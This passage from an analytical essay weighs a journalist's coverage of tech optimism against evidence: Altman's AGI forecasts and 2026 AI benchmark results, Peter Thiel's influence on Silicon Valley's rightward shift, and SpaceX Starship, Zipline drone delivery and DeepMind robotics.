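| June 2025 | Systems that can figure out novel insights will likely arrive in 2026 | Right, at least in mathematics |
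| June 2025 | Robots that can do tasks in the real world may arrive in 2027 | Open |
| August 2026 | OpenAI will have an internal system it would call AGI by the end of 2026 | Open, with weeks left |

Altman's record of predictions is mixed, and too short to calculate a success rate. His one clear miss was about fusion, in which he had also invested. He has hedged his AI predictions more, and they have been more accurate.

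Altman's statements about AGI have been inconsistent. He told Forbes for a February 2026 profile, *Sam Altman Explains Our AI Future* (2026), that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it." A few days later he took it back, saying he had meant it as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one" and that AGI still needed "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs." The news note *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* (2026), which quotes this exchange, treats it as a comic near-announcement. Like Nolan's report, it shows Altman overreaching and then retreating, which doesn't quite match the unwavering believer Rogers describes.

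The August forecast comes from a TIME interview, which eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* summarizes. Lockwood, who keeps a running list of such predictions, quotes TIME's report that OpenAI was "not quite yet" there. Lockwood also notes that Altman called AGI "not a super-useful term" in 2025. The forecast is about what OpenAI would call AGI, so the company can make it come true by using the label.

### What AI could do by late 2026

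Test results are better evidence than any of these statements. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of the problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site QbitAI (量子位), reports that the model solved the last problem no AI had solved before, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated.

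Those problems had known answers. On October 6, OpenAI went further and posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, according to Retraction Watch. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes one result, a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely any efficient algorithm can approximate the best answer to certain hard problems. Specialists had worked on the conjecture for years.

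Adamczewski and Bloom caution in *FrontierMath Erdős* that companies publish successes and keep quiet about failures, so readers of announcements like this see "a numerator without a denominator." But for the October release, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model had about 4,000 problems to try, so it made progress on roughly 9 percent.

Adamczewski and Bloom ran a more controlled test. They chose 68 open problems from a list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and gave five AI models $300 per problem, with no human help. A solution counted only if the proof checker Lean accepted it. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3 percent), and the other four models solved none. Nobody had solved any of these problems before, so 3 percent is a better result than the comparison with 97.6 percent suggests.

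Company figures can also depend on how a test is set up. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports 62.7 percent in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It used its own standard harness, the software that passes the game to the model and lets it keep notes, and a different harness may explain much of the gap. Rogers's suspicion is useful for numbers like these. It is much less useful for a proof that a computer has checked, because readers can accept the proof without trusting Altman.

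Paid work is closer to OpenAI's definition of AGI, which is about most economically valuable work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, when the best agent scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for GPT-6 Astra, even though Astra had nearly finished the hardest tier of FrontierMath. By that measure, Altman's talk of agents joining the workforce in 2025 was premature, but the rise from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in 13 months was very fast.

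This is the independent evidence that the arithmetic allowed for, and it should persuade readers far more than Altman's tone, though none of it amounts to superintelligence. The past two years count against dismissing the 2024 forecast as founder talk.

Altman still sounds certain. In Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026), he predicts that nothing known in the universe will be smarter than OpenAI's next models. Sanders (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* that Altman said on a December 6 podcast that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity," the hypothetical point at which AI advances too fast for people to understand or control. His examples of what might follow included nanobots and a space elevator.

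On the same podcast, he said it was hard to have a strong intuition about how quickly much smarter models could do such things, and whether it would take "a thousand years or a hundred years or something else." He was not very confident that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human input, would go well for people. He wanted limits on how fast and how far it could go, and said this was hard to accept for a "natural-born tech accelerationist." A week earlier, he and Brockman had called for AI labs to agree on how smart their systems may become, with safeguards in place before each step up, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

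If Altman sounds certain almost regardless of the facts, these doubts deserve more attention than his prediction of a space elevator. He risks nothing by predicting a space elevator, but a limit on how smart OpenAI's models can get would also limit what OpenAI can sell. His motives may still be partly commercial, since warning people about a product's power is also a way to advertise it, and limits might suit a company that is already ahead.

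## Investors' politics and engineering promises, 2023 to 2026

While at Business Insider, Rogers also tried to explain why so many people in tech had moved to the right. According to Roush, one of Rogers's articles tied the shift to Peter Thiel's thinking. If this explanation is right, some founders and investors moved toward Donald Trump because of Thiel's arguments, and would have moved less, or later, without him.

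### Thiel's ideas and the investors' interests

In 2009 Thiel wrote that he no longer believed freedom and democracy were compatible. In *Zero to One* (2014), he argues that founders should aim for a monopoly, because competition eliminates the profits that pay for long-term projects. He has also complained for years that technology outside computing has stalled.

Thiel clearly influenced some important people. JD Vance, now vice president, called a talk by Thiel at Yale Law School "the most significant moment" of his time there, according to the University of Queensland (2025). Thiel later introduced Vance to Trump (Fortune, 2024). Several of Thiel's associates took government jobs in Trump's first term, including Ken Howery, a PayPal colleague who became ambassador to Sweden, and Michael Kratsios, a former chief of staff at Thiel Capital who became the White House's deputy chief technology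 officer (Fortune, 2024). But people can owe someone a career without sharing his philosophy, so the appointments are better evidence of Thiel's network than of the influence of his ideas. Vance's comment is stronger evidence that Thiel's ideas had influence, because he credited a talk.

The timing is a problem for the claim. According to Fortune, Thiel was the only voice in Silicon Valley supporting Trump in 2016, when he donated more than $1 million and spoke at the Republican convention. He had published his main ideas by then, and hardly anyone followed him. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz didn't endorse Trump until July 2024. Something else probably changed in between, although ideas can take years to spread.

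The best rival explanation, which Andreessen himself gives, is that the government had begun to threaten their business. In an account quoted in the Transnational Institute's *The Rise of the Techno-Tyrants*, he says Biden's officials planned, after a second election win, to single out two or three large companies for regulation on national security grounds, and were willing to make AI research secret to do it. He says he and Horowitz then agreed in the West Wing parking lot that they were for Trump. Their firm makes its money from companies that aren't big yet, so a policy that favored two or three large ones would hurt it badly.

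They had other interests at stake. In 2023 the federal securities regulator sued Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange in which Andreessen Horowitz had invested early. Biden also proposed a minimum tax on households worth more than $100 million that would count gains on assets they hadn't sold. Founders and venture capitalists hold much of their wealth in shares of private companies, which are hard to sell, so they had more reason than most rich people to dislike the tax.

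These interests explain the timing better than Thiel's ideas do. But Andreessen's story is only one side's account of a private meeting, and it flatters his side by making the officials seem unreasonable. The Transnational Institute argues that the story obscures other reasons for the elite's turn to far-right ideologies. The Intercept (2024) traces Silicon Valley's right-wing history back more than 100 years, which would make Thiel one figure in a long tradition. Most plausibly, regulation gave investors a reason to switch sides, and Thiel had arguments and a candidate ready for them. Rogers's claim is reasonable if he meant that Thiel shaped the switch, but much weaker if he meant that Thiel caused it.

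*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), published nine months before Andreessen endorsed Trump, shows little sign of Thiel's influence. It calls AI "a universal problem solver" and argues that slowing it down will cause deaths, which Andreessen considers "a form of murder." He doesn't count the deaths that AI itself might cause. He also writes that techno-optimists aren't necessarily left wing or right wing. His list of 56 "patron saints" includes the fictional character John Galt but not Thiel. Both men treat stagnation as an enemy, but Andreessen praises competition, while Thiel praises monopoly.

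### Whether the rocket flies

Techno-optimists also make promises about hardware, and these are easier to test. In his Scientific American article on Starship, Rogers calls the rocket the kind of gleaming future that techno-optimists "are always promising." Musk wants it to carry between 110 and 165 tons to orbit, about five times what a space shuttle could. SpaceX plans to reuse both stages and foresees 1,000 launches a year, which would make reaching orbit very cheap. NASA wanted to use Starship to land astronauts on the moon in 2027, and Musk wants it to take settlers to Mars.

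Altman used Musk's certainty about Mars as a benchmark for conviction. Rogers asked whether SpaceX's rocket flies, and in August 2025, when he was writing, it mostly didn't. He put the year's score at "explosions, four; SpaceX, zero," counting three test flights and an upper stage that blew up on the launchpad. The score is a joke, but it is slightly unfair because the booster flew back to the launch tower in both January and March.

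Much of the article is about weight. Engineers describe how light a rocket stage is by its structural ratio, which is its weight without propellant divided by its weight with propellant. John Dec, an aerospace engineer at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told Rogers that the ratio is usually around 0.1. SpaceX is aiming for 0.05.

A hypothetical upper stage with 1,710 tons of propellant would weigh 90 tons empty at SpaceX's ratio and 190 tons at the usual ratio. The propellant can bring the same total weight to orbit in either case, so the extra 100 tons come out of the payload. A rocket that could have carried 165 tons would carry 65.

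SpaceX therefore has a strong reason to make Starship as light as it can, and some engineers suspect that it is too light to survive. After the January flight, the company reported that vibrations several times stronger than in testing had stressed the propulsion hardware. It strengthened the fuel lines and added vents. The company gave a different cause for the March failure, but according to a purported insider leak that circulated online, vibrations were to blame again. The upper stage is also harder to bring back than the booster, because it returns at 17,500 miles per hour instead of about 4,600, so each pound must shed about 14 times as much energy.

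SpaceX didn't answer Rogers's questions, and he tells readers that the engineers are speculating. He quotes Will Lockett, a persistent critic of the company, who argued that vibrations could destroy the rocket even with a fraction of its planned payload. But he also quotes Jonathan McDowell, a Harvard astrophysicist who tracks launches and saw no "showstoppers," and he notes that SpaceX blew up many Falcon 9 rockets before that model became extremely reliable.

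McDowell's view seems to have held up better so far. SpaceX flew Starship again in August and October 2025, and both times the upper stage released dummy satellites and made a controlled splashdown in the Indian Ocean. Those flights count against Lockett's claim, since the rocket survived with a fraction of its payload. But neither flight carried anything close to 110 tons, so they don't show how much the repairs have reduced the rocket's payload capacity, a question McDowell himself raised.

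### Whether anyone wants drone delivery

When Rogers visited Zipline in 2026, it had been flying blood and vaccines to remote clinics in Rwanda and Ghana for about a decade, using small planes that dropped their cargo by parachute. In Scientific American's *Drone delivery has reached America’s backyards*, he reports that vaccine shortages in Ghana were 60 percent shorter at facilities that used Zipline than at those that didn't, though the two groups may have differed in other ways. In Rwanda, researchers found that blood reached mountainous areas more than an hour and a half sooner than by truck, and that losses from expired blood fell by 67 percent.

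Delivering a burrito to a backyard in an American suburb means hitting a target the size of a lounge chair, while the parachute drops needed an area about the size of two parking spaces. Zipline's new drone hovers roughly 300 feet up and lowers a box on a line. The box has its own propellers and cameras, so it can correct its course in the wind and tell concrete from a swimming pool.

Rogers thinks slick engineering isn't enough and that Zipline has to show people want the service. He finds mostly encouraging signs that they do. The company makes thousands of deliveries a day, and on one busy day 20 percent of the homes in one of its areas ordered something. Zipline had expected 30 to 40 drones to cover a ten-mile radius and now says it needs a lot more. By comparison, Amazon's drones have made about 16,000 deliveries since 2022.

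That is real demand, but one heavy day in one area is probably close to the best case. Rogers doesn't report what customers pay or whether Zipline makes money on a delivery. Many people might order lunch by drone while it's cheap and stop when the price goes up.

He also leaves out Zipline's boldest goal. In May 2025, chief executive Keller Rinaudo Cliffton said the company needed to be making a million deliveries a day in two and a half years, or by about November 2027, according to DroneDJ's *How Zipline delivery drones are quietly beating Amazon to the punch* (2025). Rogers's own figures make this look very unlikely. Amazon delivers 1.6 million packages a day across the United States, mostly by truck. If Zipline was making 5,000 deliveries a day in August 2026, it would have to double that number about every two months to reach a million on time. If each drone made 30 deliveries a day,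 Zipline would need more than 33,000 drones, and its factory can build 15,000 a year.

More drones would also crowd the sky. Giuseppe Loianno, who runs a robotics laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, told Rogers that competing companies would have to share flight corridors, which might not follow the most efficient routes. Chase Murray, who directs a drone research facility at the University at Buffalo, said it had been hard to get ideas, technology and regulation to line up. The Federal Aviation Administration had proposed a rule to allow routine flights beyond the operator's sight, but companies still relied on limited approvals and waivers.

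Rogers heard barely a whir from the drone at the test site, but that was a demonstration on a cattle ranch. DroneLife (2026) reports that communities have raised concerns about noise and that Zipline has announced new flight software to make deliveries quieter. The improvement is in "modeled sound exposure," which is calculated, so people living nearby may not find the deliveries quieter.

### Whether robots work outside the laboratory

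Google DeepMind's promise is the hardest of these to test. In *Google DeepMind wants to build an AI brain*, Rogers describes an attempt to apply to robots what made large language models so powerful. The company wants to train a model on enough data that a skill learned on one job, or in one robot body, carries over to another.

Gemini Robotics 2, which DeepMind introduced in July 2026, uses one model to observe the room, plan the steps of a task and check whether each has worked. Another model turns camera images and instructions into movements. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, DeepMind's head of robotics, Parada (2026), writes that the system can control a humanoid from its feet to its fingertips. She says a smaller version can adapt to an unfamiliar two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. She calls the release a milestone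 toward "solving AGI in the physical world."

Rogers judges the robots by whether they can cope with the messy spaces people live in. Kanishka Rao, an engineer at DeepMind, told him that a robot has to understand its own body to do backflips, but has to understand the world to make scrambled eggs. Rogers reports that the new robots can fetch snacks, change lightbulbs and tie knots. He notes that an extraordinary amount of money depends on machines that "still struggle with everyday chores." BMW has put humanoids in one of its factories, where conditions are much more predictable than in a kitchen.

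DeepMind's own announcement supports his caution. In it, Parada mentions the robot sealing a ziplock bag but doesn't say how often it succeeds, and she writes that her team is still working toward human-level dexterity. Constantin (2026) also reports in *Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids* that dexterity lags.

The missing odds matter because the chance of failure grows with each step in a chore. If each of five steps worked 40 percent of the time, to use an illustrative figure, a robot with one try at each would finish the chore about 1 percent of the time. If it could notice a failure and try each step up to three times, it would finish about 30 percent of the time. So the planning model's ability to spot mistakes matters a lot, at least when a mistake does no damage and the robot can try again, as it can with a ziplock bag but not with a dropped egg.

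On November 10, eight weeks after Rogers's article, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a successor from DeepMind with better dexterity, reliability and safety. InfoQ's *DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 Aims to Make Robots Safer, More Dexterous* (2026) adds that DeepMind designed it to learn faster. Those are the right things to work on, but success rates for everyday chores in homes the robots had never seen would be better evidence of progress than a new version.

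### Access and standards of proof

Rogers jokes as much in these articles as in his essays, but he generally holds himself to a higher standard of proof. When he wrote about Altman, his evidence was mostly what Altman had said, and he left out some of the qualifications. In the Starship article he gives weights, speeds and temperatures, quotes experts who disagree, and labels their guesses as guesses. He is also much more willing to report success. This is easier when he writes about a machine, because he can check whether a rocket came back without having to judge what its maker believes.

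Rogers is less strict with companies that give him access. Zipline gave him a demonstration and a factory tour, and he lets Cliffton's claim to be "about six times quieter" than the nearest competitor stand without an independent measurement. He also visited DeepMind's robots. He was harsher on SpaceX, which didn't reply to him, and Altman, who declined to talk. Four cases are too few to prove a pattern, and the facts explain some of the difference, since Zipline was delivering packages while Starship was exploding. But Cliffton also raises money by describing a huge future, and Rogers doesn't examine that incentive in the Zipline article.
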